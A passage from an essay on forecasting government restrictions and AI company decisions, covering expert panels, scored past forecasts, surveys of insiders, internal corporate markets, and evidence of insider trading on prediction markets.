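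Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos, which they took as a sign that models had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They saw the earliest possible trigger in Europe, where new powers under the EU's AI Act were due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later restriction argued that companies' own caution would make government orders unnecessary. They also thought governments tend to regulate how people deploy and use a product, and seldom stop a company from releasing it.

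The next few weeks tested both views.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 19 | The survey opens |
| June 2 | President Trump signs an order creating voluntary government vetting of advanced models before release |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| June 10 | The survey closes |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 26 | The government lets Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group, and OpenAI limits its new model to approved customers |

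The Memo's *Public access delays to intelligence & the Claude Fable 5 ban* (2026) calls the June 12 directive the first export control on a commercial language model already in use. Anthropic withdrew both models in 90 minutes, and traders were soon betting on when they would return. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their flagship products with little notice.

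The directive did not count for LEAP's question, which required a restriction on the release itself. The forecasters who expected late restrictions were right that governments prefer to act on products already in use, but probably few of them expected such drastic action within two days of the survey's close.

Having a Commerce official on the panel might not have helped predict the export controls on Anthropic's models. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports a senior official's claim that the department acted because of how Anthropic responded to concerns about Fable. If that is true, the decision resulted from a quarrel around the time of the launch, and even the official who signed the directive could not have predicted it in May. In contrast, the people drafting the June 2 order must have known, while the first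 panelists were filling in their answers, that the government was about to start vetting models before release, and their knowledge would have been very relevant to the question.

### Whether the event has already happened

O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request. OpenAI expected wider availability within weeks and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

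This is much closer to what LEAP asked about, because a government stepped in before the public release over cybersecurity risks. But it made a request, and the June 2 order describes participation in the vetting as voluntary. Whether that counts as a restriction depends partly on what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused. Two weeks earlier, they had shut down the best models of OpenAI's main rival. The institute said it would monitor the news about GPT-5.6 but does not seem to have published a ruling since.

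Later reporting has made the question harder to settle. According to a repost titled *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models. CNBC cited two unnamed people, and a White House official told the network that the government does not approve private companies' releases. In September Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that almost nobody knew what was in the government's framework for deciding which models companies could release. The 132 pages of records about it that the group Protect Democracy had obtained revealed very little. In October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* of a "de facto" licensing system, but it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

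The actor that made the decision is still keeping information about it secret. To rule on GPT-5.6, the institute would need to know whether the government made a request or gave an order, and the officials and executives who know best were not on the panel.

If the answer is yes, the event came 16 days after the survey closed. Spreading the median expert's 25% evenly over the period to 2028 would give less than a 1% chance of it happening that soon. The squared errors would be 0.56 for the 2028 forecast, 0.25 for 2030 and 0.06 for 2034. If the answer is no, there will be nothing to score until 2028 unless a government imposes a clearer restriction first. Even a yes would be only one surprise, and a well-calibrated panel should occasionally be surprised.

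A forecast of government restrictions may be too late because the pool lacks officials, but also because the forecasters underestimate AI progress. Governments restrict models because of what the models can do, and LEAP's experts have been slow to foresee new capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a hard programming test to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

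An organizer could separate errors about technology from errors about government decisions by asking panelists when a model will be able to do a particular dangerous task, and how soon after that a government would step in. If panelists predicted the capability too late but were about right on how long the government would take to respond, the panel would need better forecasts of technology more than it needed officials as members.

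### Scoring older policy forecasts

In a smaller exercise in 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in AI development, held a two-day workshop for about 20 professional forecasters and AI experts. *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median forecasts, each from only five or six people on average. Participants thought the US was unlikely to take any policy action before 2027 that would noticeably reduce the risk of human extinction. Nobody can score that forecast, but some of the narrower ones have outcomes.

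| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US requires reports on large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Arguably yes | 0.72 |
| US limits computing power for training by 2025, without an AI catastrophe first | 10% | No | 0.01 |
| US president opposes an AI race by 2025 | 8.5% | No | 0.01 |
| Both candidates discuss AI meaningfully in a 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No | 0.16 |
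| Open-source developers match GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes | 0.30 |
| Three of the largest labs jointly commit to limits before 2027 | 50% | Disputable | 0.25 |

The average score is 0.24, about what someone would get by answering 50% to everything. Most of that comes from one row. Five months after the workshop, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. If a requirement that lasted 15 months doesn't count, the average falls to 0.13. The outcome in the last row is just as debatable, though the score there is 0.25 either way. In May 2024, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not keep below set thresholds.

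Six questions are too few to show how good the participants were at forecasting. Still, their biggest error was on a question about an order that one president could issue alone, and their next biggest was on a question about companies choosing to give their models away. DeepSeek released a model well beyond GPT-4 under a permissive license in January 2025, and nobody at the workshop could have known what its management would decide.

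The participants also raised their forecast of limits on computing power from 10% to 30% when they assumed a moderate AI catastrophe. Similarly, most of the Council on Foreign Relations' experts later named an accident as the most likely trigger. But a dispute over one model's safeguards was apparently enough to prompt the June directive.

Some forecasts with deadlines in 2025 came from larger crowds. In *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked the crowd on its platform, which has since closed, about broad new controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) between May and December of that year. The forecast started near 55%, had fallen to 10% three weeks before the deadline according to the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page, and ended at 5%. A play-money market, *Will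 OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, stood at 4% in early 2025. The table adds three questions from Metaculus. None of the events happened by the end of 2025.

| Decision | Forecast | Where and when | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad new US export controls on AI | 55% | RAND Forecasting Initiative, May 2025 | 0.30 |
| US limits on foreign access to some AI services | 22% | Metaculus, December 2024 | 0.05 |
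| US reporting rules for large buyers of AI chips | 21% | Metaculus, December 2024 | 0.04 |
| US or California licenses for training large models | 10% | Metaculus, October 2024 | 0.01 |
| A leading lab announces a training pause | 4% | Play-money market, early 2025 | 0.00 |

As in the tournaments on governments, these scores look good mainly because the events in question didn't happen, and answering 0% throughout would have beaten the crowds. In the second row, the good score also depended on the deadline. By October 2025 the Metaculus forecast of limits on foreign access had dropped to 1.9%, which was right for the deadline at the end of December, but the Commerce Department did something very similar less than six months later.

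### Forecasting the form of a decision

In several of these cases, forecasters struggled mainly to guess what form a decision would take. dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023), in *Will the US enact export controls for some generative AI software*, asked Metaculus users whether the government would do this before 2026. The forecast was 75% in December 2024. The next month, the Biden administration issued a rule that required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In May, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. The forecast was still 65% in September but had fallen to 18% by late October. No comparable rule was issued or dropped in between, so forecasters probably changed their minds about whether an abandoned rule counts. A 75% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.06 if it does and 0.56 if it doesn't.

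Most existing questions about such measures would not count the June directive. LEAP's criteria excluded it because it came after the release. The workshop had defined export controls on models as a ban on open-sourcing powerful ones, and neither Fable nor Mythos was open. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) covered the right dates, from November 2025 to July 2026, but it required controls that apply broadly and are not limited to a single entity. The directive named two models from one company. In Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025), users gave a 25% chance that the US would mandate safety checks on AI models before January 20, 2029. The vetting that began in June is formally voluntary, so it may not count either.

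The question writers were also outsiders, and they reasonably imagined that an official might restrict a model by publishing rules that apply to everyone. An official could have told them that a letter or phone call to one company was also an option. An organizer without such a contact could still add a broader question, such as whether any government action will keep a leading model from some of its intended customers for a week or more. For the Wave 9 period, that question would have clearly resolved yes on June 19.

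Companies' choices can surprise forecasters in the same way. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines why a survey's respondents mispredicted results on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Many of them thought AI companies would avoid reporting improvements because high scores would bring unwelcome scrutiny, and they overestimated this reluctance. This explanation is a guess based on the few dozen respondents who gave reasons, but outsiders could easily make such a mistake. The respondents had identified a sensible motive for not reporting improvements, and couldn't tell how much weight companies gave it against the reasons to publish.

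## Asking the actors, or people close to them

A forecaster who can only guess what a company's managers care about could try asking them, or someone who works for them. Many people would instead try to picture the decision from the managers' side, and they usually expect this to help. In a survey of 336 people, 68% predicted that participants in various tests of understanding others would do better if they imagined the other person's perspective.

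*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports that survey and 25 experiments testing whether adopting another person's perspective helps people judge that person more accurately. Some participants were told to adopt the other person's perspective, and a control group was not. The tasks included naming the emotion in a photo of a face, spotting fake smiles and lies on video, and guessing which films, jokes or activities a stranger, friend or spouse would like. Overall, the instruction lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.13 to 0.32). Most of the harm was in judging strangers from photos and videos. The instruction hardly changed how many preferences and opinions people predicted correctly.

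The last experiment involved 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion questions on a seven-point scale, where random guessing would get about three exactly right. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one included a group of predictors who could question their partners.

| What the predictor did first | Exactly right, out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate |
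|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day in the partner's life | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the questions (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all the questions | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking about all the questions raised the score by 1.5 standard deviations, a very large effect. Asking about half of them helped only with that half. Despite this benefit, predictors who had asked were only slightly more confident than those who hadn't.

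These results fit Green and Armstrong's finding that thinking about the parties' roles in a conflict doesn't improve forecasts. But the couples had an easy task. The partners had no reason to mislead each other, and the researchers checked predictions against what the partners wrote a few minutes later, not what they went on to do.

### Stated intentions

People's intentions predict their behavior moderately well. In a 2002 review of 422 studies, the psychologist Paschal Sheeran found an average correlation of 0.53 between the two. In the studies that allowed a finer breakdown, which were mostly about health habits, about 47% of people who intended to do something failed to do it, while only 7% of those who didn't intend to do it did it anyway. So a forecaster should allow for delays if an engineer at Northgate sincerely says that Heron will launch in March, but can rely more on her word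 if she sincerely says it won't.

Vicki Morwitz, Joel Steckel and Alok Gupta found in a 2007 paper that shoppers' intentions predict sales better over short periods than long ones, for existing products than new ones, and for a specific brand or model than a whole category. A question about Heron in the next month should therefore get a more useful answer than one about Northgate's plans for powerful models in general, although the Mythos contract shows that a question can also be too specific.

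Asking can also change what people do. In 1993 Morwitz, Eric Johnson and David Schmittlein reported that households that answered a single question about whether they intended to buy a car were about a third more likely to buy one in the following months. Later reviews found that such effects are usually small. A survey question is unlikely to push Northgate into a launch that costs millions, but asking whether it has rehearsed an emergency shutdown might well prompt a rehearsal.

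### Asking about other people

Pollsters usually ask people how they will vote. Rothschild and Wolfers (2016), in *Forecasting Elections*, show that asking them who they think will win gives more accurate forecasts. They estimate that voters answer this question as if each had polled twenty friends.

To see how much that could help, suppose 52% of voters support a candidate and a pollster reaches 101 of them. If they all state their own choice, a majority of the sample will back the real winner about 66% of the time. If each one instead names whoever leads among herself and twenty randomly chosen voters, the majority will name the winner about 93% of the time. (Real friends tend to vote alike, so it may take many more than twenty of them to learn this much.)

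Asking people what they expect to happen also has a good record in practice. LSE (2014), a London School of Economics blog post, compares forecasting methods over the last 100 days of the seven US presidential elections from 1988 to 2012. Surveys that asked people who they expected to win were more accurate than polls of voting intentions, prediction markets, experts and statistical models. On average, their error was less than half that of the intention polls.

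Another approach is to ask people how their friends, family and colleagues will vote. *Asking about social circles improves election predictions* (Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) found that this predicted the 2016 US and 2017 French presidential elections better than asking people about their own votes. Bruine de Bruin, Galesic and colleagues later found the same in two elections with many parties. In 2020, questions about social circles and about expected winners again predicted vote shares better than the usual question, but Galesic reports that they also suggested Donald Trump might narrowly win the Electoral College, and he lost.

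An election combines millions of choices, and every respondent can observe a few of them. A US Senate vote is similar on a smaller scale. If aides from 20 offices each know how their own senator and two others will vote, together they could account for up to 60 of the 100 votes. They would be much less help in forecasting whether one committee chair will let the bill reach a vote.

Northgate's launch decision is more like the chair's. If only ten of its 200 employees have heard the date from an executive, their answers will barely move the average. The employees' expectations are useful only if the organizer can find those ten. She should therefore also ask each employee whether they have discussed the launch with anyone who will be in the meeting, and look separately at the answers of those who have. Nobody seems to have tested this version of the social-circle question on a company's staff.

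### Markets inside companies

A few companies have let employees bet on the company's own plans. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Cowgill had helped start Google's markets. Ford employees' forecasts of weekly car sales had a mean squared error 25% lower than the company expert's, but the sample was small and chance could explain the difference. Koch's markets, which covered only outside events such as commodity prices, showed almost no bias.

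Google employees' forecasts in prediction markets were informative but too optimistic. The optimism was mainly in markets on whether projects would finish on time, the outcomes employees could influence most. Some of it came from mood. On days when Google's share price rose by 2%, prices for good outcomes were three or four percentage points higher than usual, but the effect soon faded.

Members of the project team and their friends, who made 10% of the trades, leaned toward optimism and earned no reliable profit despite their inside knowledge. Experienced programmers at headquarters were less optimistic and did better than other traders. A forecaster who can reach only one person at Northgate might therefore prefer a veteran on a neighboring team to someone on the launch team, at least if the question is whether the work will be done in time.

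A forecaster should avoid asking five people who share an office. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that Google employees who sat within a few feet of each other tended to make similar trades.

A fixed correction for the optimism, such as reading a launch team's 80% as 65%, can go out of date. Google's bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the period that Cowgill and Zitzewitz studied, as experienced traders bet against it, so a correction that was right in the first year would have been wrong by the third.

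Predicting whether executives will approve a project is different from predicting whether it will be ready. The best evidence on approval comes from *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, by Schwarz, who launched another internal market at the company in 2020. Employees bet on when offices would reopen and how much they could work from home, and several times the market gave a new policy a high probability long before management adopted it. This account is the founder's recollection and doesn't count the market's misses, but it suggests that staff can sometimes foresee their managers' choices.

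Schwarz also ran a contest on language models in 2022. Six months in, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and employees who worked close to Google's own models were much less surprised than management. The contest hadn't helped the executives, because its questions were about Google's products. The executives needed to know about OpenAI's and Microsoft's products, and Google's staff were outsiders to those companies too.

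These markets spread information that managers often want to contain. When Schwarz tried the idea at Waymo, the self-driving car company, a vice president told him that the forecasts would help divisions share safety data, and that the vice president's own division wanted the opposite. An Anthropic employee announced in 2024 that the company had started an internal market for its decision-makers. Its prices might be excellent forecasts of Anthropic's releases, but members of a public forecasting pool can't see them.

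### Public promises

Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies and governments announce. In a public commitment, an actor says what it will do if a particular event happens, knowing that customers, rivals and regulators will read it.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it committed to pausing development and release if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) explained that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It replaced some hard commitments with public goals and promised to grade its own progress. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*,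 one executive also said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its word. Some of them now regard any AI company's safety commitments as worthless. Williams and Freund are less harsh in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They think the revised policy makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't have kept. They had already thought a real pause unlikely, partly because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent protection.

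The footnote was public, so a careful outsider could have discounted the pledge without inside knowledge. But interviewing Anthropic's leaders in 2023 might have made a forecast worse. The leaders may have sincerely meant to pause, and neither they nor the interviewer could have known what the leaders would think about pausing in 2026.

A forecast that relies on a pledge therefore needs several estimates. Suppose Northgate has promised to pause if Heron fails a safety test. The chance of a failure is 30%, the chance that the promise will still be in force is 60%, and the chance that Northgate would then honor it is 70%. The chance that the pledge leads to a pause is then only about 13%. Whether a promise is still in force can change quickly. Anthropic lists three more versions of its policy that took effect within about three months of the February version.

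The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, have weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, so it isn't a neutral judge, but Anthropic's own account supports the index's description of Anthropic. The index also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind have since expressed support for a pause that other leading developers would join, though this is little evidence of what any of them would do alone.

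In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 30 yes-or-no checks to score 16 companies on the eight commitments that the Biden administration had obtained, mostly in 2023. The average score was 53%, ranging from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise. Companies got credit only for what they had disclosed by the end of 2024, and a company that guards its weights well has good reason not to describe how. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed the company's behavior, because the company may have promised what it was already doing. Such promises are less useful for regulation, but they are the ones a forecaster can rely on most.

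The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter standard to the promises that 16 companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and found that most of the companies had not done everything they promised. Some cases are hard to score because the company interprets its own rules. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over whether OpenAI had released a model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and no independent body could settle the matter before the release.

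Statements about upcoming products are easier to check, since the product either appears or doesn't. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-5 would arrive within months and that the company would not release its o3 model separately. In April he announced a change of plans, and OpenAI released o3 that month and GPT-5 in August. Altman was roughly right about when GPT-5 would arrive, but he was wrong about o3 even though he ran the company.

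Governments keep more of their promises than their reputation suggests. In a 2017 study of more than 20,000 election pledges in 12 countries, Robert Thomson and colleagues found that parties that governed alone kept the largest share, while coalition partners kept fewer. The record on AI is mixed. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI, and President Trump did so on his first day back in office. Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models that same year and won a large majority, but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Labour's promise was harder to keep because the party had to draft a law and remain committed to it, whereas Trump only had to sign an order. Broad promises are even less useful for forecasting. The administration that barred foreigners from Fable in June 2026 had promised a year earlier to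 cut red tape for AI companies.

### Getting people to answer

The people who know most are usually the hardest to survey. Few members of the AI panels worked at leading labs, and politicians' offices are no easier to survey. When Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues surveyed senior staff in the US Congress in 2016, only about one in ten responded.

The Future of Life Institute emailed 35 questions to nine AI companies in April 2026, and five replied. Those five also received the five highest overall grades in its index, partly because the index gives credit for replying and because replies gave the graders more evidence. Still, the four companies that did not reply include xAI and DeepSeek, whose plans a forecaster would especially want to know. Even a reply may not reveal much. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said it had an internal plan for keeping highly advanced AI under control but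 had not published it because so much was still uncertain.

People may answer strategically. Suppose Northgate's spokesman would deny any plan to release Heron 90% of the time when there is no plan and 70% of the time when there is one. A denial then lowers the probability of a plan only from 50% to 44%.

Anonymity is the most common remedy, and a technique called randomized response gives a stronger form of it. Each employee privately tosses a coin. If it lands heads she answers "yes" whatever the truth, and if it lands tails she answers honestly, so nobody can tell what a particular "yes" means. If a share s of the staff expect a release, the share who answer "yes" should be

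0.5 + 0.5s.

If 21 out of 30 say "yes", s is about 40%. In the best-known test of such methods, Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro (2016) compared survey answers with the official result of a 2011 abortion referendum in Mississippi. Direct questions badly underestimated the "no" vote, while randomized response and other indirect methods came much closer.

That test had far more voters than Northgate has informed employees. With 30 respondents, the coin tosses add so much noise that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 73%. With one chief executive, the method is nearly useless, and a "no" would still reveal her true answer. The method protects people from exposure, but it doesn't release them from a contract that forbids them to discuss the launch at all.

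People may feel safer answering questions about others than about themselves. The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic works, suggests that voters are less embarrassed to report a friend's unpopular choice than their own. An engineer may likewise be more willing to say that her colleagues seem nervous about Heron than to say that she is nervous herself. The election studies support asking large groups of voters such questions, but there seems to be no comparable test on employees with secrets to keep.

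Former employees are freer to talk, but some are still restricted. The Future of Life Institute criticizes Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids disparaging the company. Former employees' knowledge also goes out of date. Someone who left Northgate in November may be able to judge its chief executive's goals from how she handled the last three launches, but may not know whether Heron passed its tests in February. No one seems to have published a comparison of former employees' forecasts with those of well-informed outsiders.

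Forecasters can also ask about procedure. An employee who can't discuss the launch date may be free to explain who has to approve a release, whether anyone has ever stopped one, and how long the safety review normally takes. Companies publish some of this information. Williams and Freund note, for instance, that under Anthropic's February policy the board and a separate trust must approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little risk. A forecaster can use such rules to work out whose decision to ask about and when it is likely to come, though not what the decision will be.

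## What trading records show about insiders and prices

A Northgate employee who would refuse to answer a forecaster's questions might still bet on Heron. She could earn thousands of dollars, and some sites would let her bet under a pseudonym. If other traders notice the bet, the price moves, and anyone who looks at the price learns something she was not allowed to disclose.

### How a secret gets into a price

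An informed trader is someone who knows more than the price reflects, through skill or through private information. Suppose Heron's contract stands at 40 cents and one order in ten comes from an insider, who buys if the launch is on and sells if it is off. The other nine come from people who know nothing and are equally likely to buy or sell. The chance that the next order is a purchase is then 0.1 + 0.45 = 55% if the launch is on, and 45% if it is off. After a purchase, Bayes' rule puts the chance of a launch at

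0.4 × 0.55 / (0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.45) ≈ 0.45.

After a sale, the probability is about 0.35. A dealer, who earns a living by offering both to buy and to sell, should therefore charge 45 cents and pay only 35. This ten-cent gap, called the spread, covers only what the dealer expects to lose to the insider. If half of all orders came from insiders, the dealer would have to charge 67 cents and pay 18, and hardly anyone else would want to trade.

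A single purchase is weak evidence. If one order in ten comes from an insider, raising the price from 40 to 80 cents takes nine more purchases than sales, which requires about 90 orders. If one order in a hundred comes from an insider, the same rise requires about 9,000 orders. In a busy market, a price can therefore stay wrong for days while an insider is trading.

Real traders also look at the size of a bet and the age of the account, so a large bet from a new account can move the price faster. But the insider wants to keep buying cheaply, and she can split her bet into small orders to avoid attention, which can delay the price change that a forecaster relies on.

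In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) tested the theory on 41.6 million trades at Kalshi. They compared contracts about a single company or person with contracts about broad quantities such as inflation or the S&P 500. Orders moved prices more in the single-name contracts, and the moves lasted, which suggests the orders carried information. Yet spreads were only modestly wider than in the broad contracts. Dealers could afford to lose to informed traders because other customers overpaid for "yes". On average, dealers earned 1.9 cents on each single-name contract, more than twice what they earned on a broad one.

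At every price level, single-name events happened less often than the price implied, so a forecaster who sees Heron at 60 cents on Kalshi should probably put the chance somewhat below 60%.

### The 3% of accounts that make prices accurate

Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Market Accuracy*, studied whose trades make prices accurate. Their data cover 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. To separate skill from luck, they replayed each account's history 10,000 times, keeping its events, bet sizes and timing but choosing at random whether it bought or sold. They called an account skilled if its real profit beat at least 95% of the replays.

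About 3% of accounts passed the test for skill, and their orders predicted both the next price change and the final outcome. The researchers also identified skilled accounts using some of the events and retested them on the rest. 44% passed again, compared with about 5% expected from luck, which means that many of these traders were skilled.

Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, take this as evidence that skilled outsiders, rather than insiders or the crowd, supply most of the accuracy. The average skilled account traded in 78 markets, and few people have inside knowledge of that many subjects. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, objects that the test cannot show how an account got its advantage. A bettor who reads injury reports quickly and an official who reads classified cables could both pass. Sports,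 politics and crypto made up about 90% of the trading, so the result is weak evidence about markets on AI companies.

An insider who bets once can't pass a test that requires at least ten events, so the April version of the paper had a separate screen for suspected insiders. It flagged 1,950 accounts that opened within a week before an event, bet at least $1,000 on that event alone, made at least $1,000 and then stopped trading. Their median profit was $2,758. Per dollar traded, these accounts moved prices more than others, and they tended to bet on the winning side.

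The last part of that finding is partly circular, because the screen flagged only accounts that had made money. Many of the flagged accounts' owners may also be innocent. Someone who joins to bet on one famous event, wins, and then stops trading would look the same as an insider. So would a regular trader who opens a new account for every bet to protect her privacy.

A revised version from June flags only 967 accounts, according to Macey and Enriques. These accounted for 0.2% of trading volume and were active in 6% of markets, far too little to explain why Polymarket's prices are accurate overall. But insiders could still matter a great deal for Heron, because a market on a secret launch date is the kind that would be among the 6%.

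### What suspicious bets prove

In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir looked for suspicious bets instead of suspicious accounts, because an employee may have inside knowledge of only one launch. They scored each pairing of an account and a market on whether the betting was large for that market, large for that account, profitable, well timed and all in one direction. They flagged 210,718 pairings in two years of Polymarket trading. The flagged pairings made money 69.9% of the time and earned about $143 million in total.

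Whether a 69.9% win rate is suspicious depends on the prices of the bets. Someone who buys only 75-cent favorites will win about 75% of the time without any special knowledge. Macey and Enriques report that in the August version of the paper, 75.03% of the flagged bets won, while the prices implied 74.35%. The group as a whole therefore beat the market by less than one percentage point.

The highest-scoring bets made about $172 million more than their prices implied, while the lower-scoring ones made $53 million less. But profit was one of the five signs used in the scoring, so some of the high scorers were probably lucky.

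In March, Mitts and Ofir called the $143 million almost certainly a lower bound on the anomalous profit, partly because they had left out bets below $500, but they no longer describe it that way. They acknowledge that a winning bet may be one side of a hedge, and that trading data alone can't show where a trader's information came from.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, an advocacy group, avoided the circularity by counting losing bets as well. It looked at every bet of $2,500 or more at a price of 35 cents or less. Its *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* reports that 14% of these long shots won across all of Polymarket and 25% won in political markets. In markets on military action, about 52% won, according to Schneier's *Insider Betting on Polymarket* (2026).

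That is hard to explain without some inside information. If uninformed long shots on military action would have won 25% of the time and informed ones always won, about 36% of the bets must have been informed. But some of the people who placed those informed bets may not have been insiders. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes large traders and bots copying the positions of suspected insiders before two rounds of strikes on Iran. A few leaks could therefore have produced many winning bets.

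### Why leaks are hard to measure

One could also ignore the accounts and measure how far the price had moved before the news came out. A simple score is

(price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price).

If Heron's contract opens at 40 cents, reaches 85 cents just before Northgate's announcement and pays a dollar, 45 cents of the 60-cent rise came before the announcement. The score is 0.45/0.60, or 75%.

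The score often fails for contracts with a deadline. Heron's contract should lose value every day without a launch. If traders think a launch is equally likely on each remaining day, a contract that opened at 40 cents on February 1 should be worth about 8 cents with ten days left. Suppose an insider then pushes the price up to 30 cents, and Northgate announces the launch the next morning. The score is (0.30 − 0.40)/0.60, or −17%, which looks like the opposite of a leak even though the price had almost quadrupled. Measuring the rise from the expected 8 cents instead gives 36%.

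In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) tried to score 12,708 Polymarket markets on military, corporate and regulatory events. He could compute a score for 88 of them, and only 12 of those scores stayed about the same when he slightly changed the assumed time of the news. His list of well-known insider cases covers 32 markets, of which he could score just one. Fourteen of the 32 dropped out because words such as "strike" or "custody" left it unclear what would count as the event.

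A launch is easier to date than a strike because the company announces it. But companies also brief journalists and customers beforehand, so the price may rise before the announcement only because traders noticed that a partner had updated its website.

### How early the information arrives

The best-documented cases suggest that insiders often trade very late, and that their trades do not always move the price much.

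| Event | When the informed trades came | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Nobel Peace Prize, October 2025 | Hours before the announcement | Rose from below 2 cents to above 70 |
| US capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 2026 | From a week before until the day before | One account paid 7 cents on average |
| Jeff Bezos missing the Super Bowl, February 2026 | During the week before | Fell from about 70 cents to 30 |
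| US-Israeli strike on Iran, February 2026 | One account started 71 minutes before the news | 17 cents |

According to Bartlett and O'Hara, the Bezos leak began when his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members then bet that Bezos would not attend. The leak was useful to outsiders because several people traded on it days ahead.

The Maduro case offers the least hope of learning from prices. Prosecutors allege that Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant who helped plan the operation, placed 13 bets between December 27 and January 2 and made about $409,881. As Macey and Enriques retell it, one account turned $38,533 into a profit of $485,346 with no noticeable effect on the price. On New Year's Day, the market price gave little sign that Maduro was about to fall.

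Six new accounts made about $1.2 million in total by betting on the Iran strike before it happened, buying at prices as low as 10 cents. The account that started trading 71 minutes before the news made roughly $553,000. The market price of 17 cents still implied that a strike by that day's deadline was unlikely.

These are famous cases, so they may not be typical. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) examined 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened. Traders had priced 43% of them at 50 cents or more a week before the first news report, 56% a day before, 64% six hours before and 78% one minute before. The late rise may partly reflect leaks and partly early reports that the researchers' search missed. For 51 scheduled central bank decisions, the share priced that high was 98% a week ahead and 100% the day before.

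Polymarket has reported that its prices are right about 90% of the time a month ahead. But 74% of its yes-or-no markets resolve "no", so much of that record comes from events that didn't happen, as in the forecasting tournaments.

Traders were much better at predicting whether something would happen than when. In January, the contract for a strike on Iran by January 31 reached 78 cents and then expired worthless. A week before the actual strike, the February 28 contract cost 20 cents and the December 31 contract cost 75. A day before the strike, the February contract had fallen to 7 cents. Across 282 sets of contracts on the same question with different deadlines, Fan and colleagues attribute only about an eighth of the information in prices to timing.

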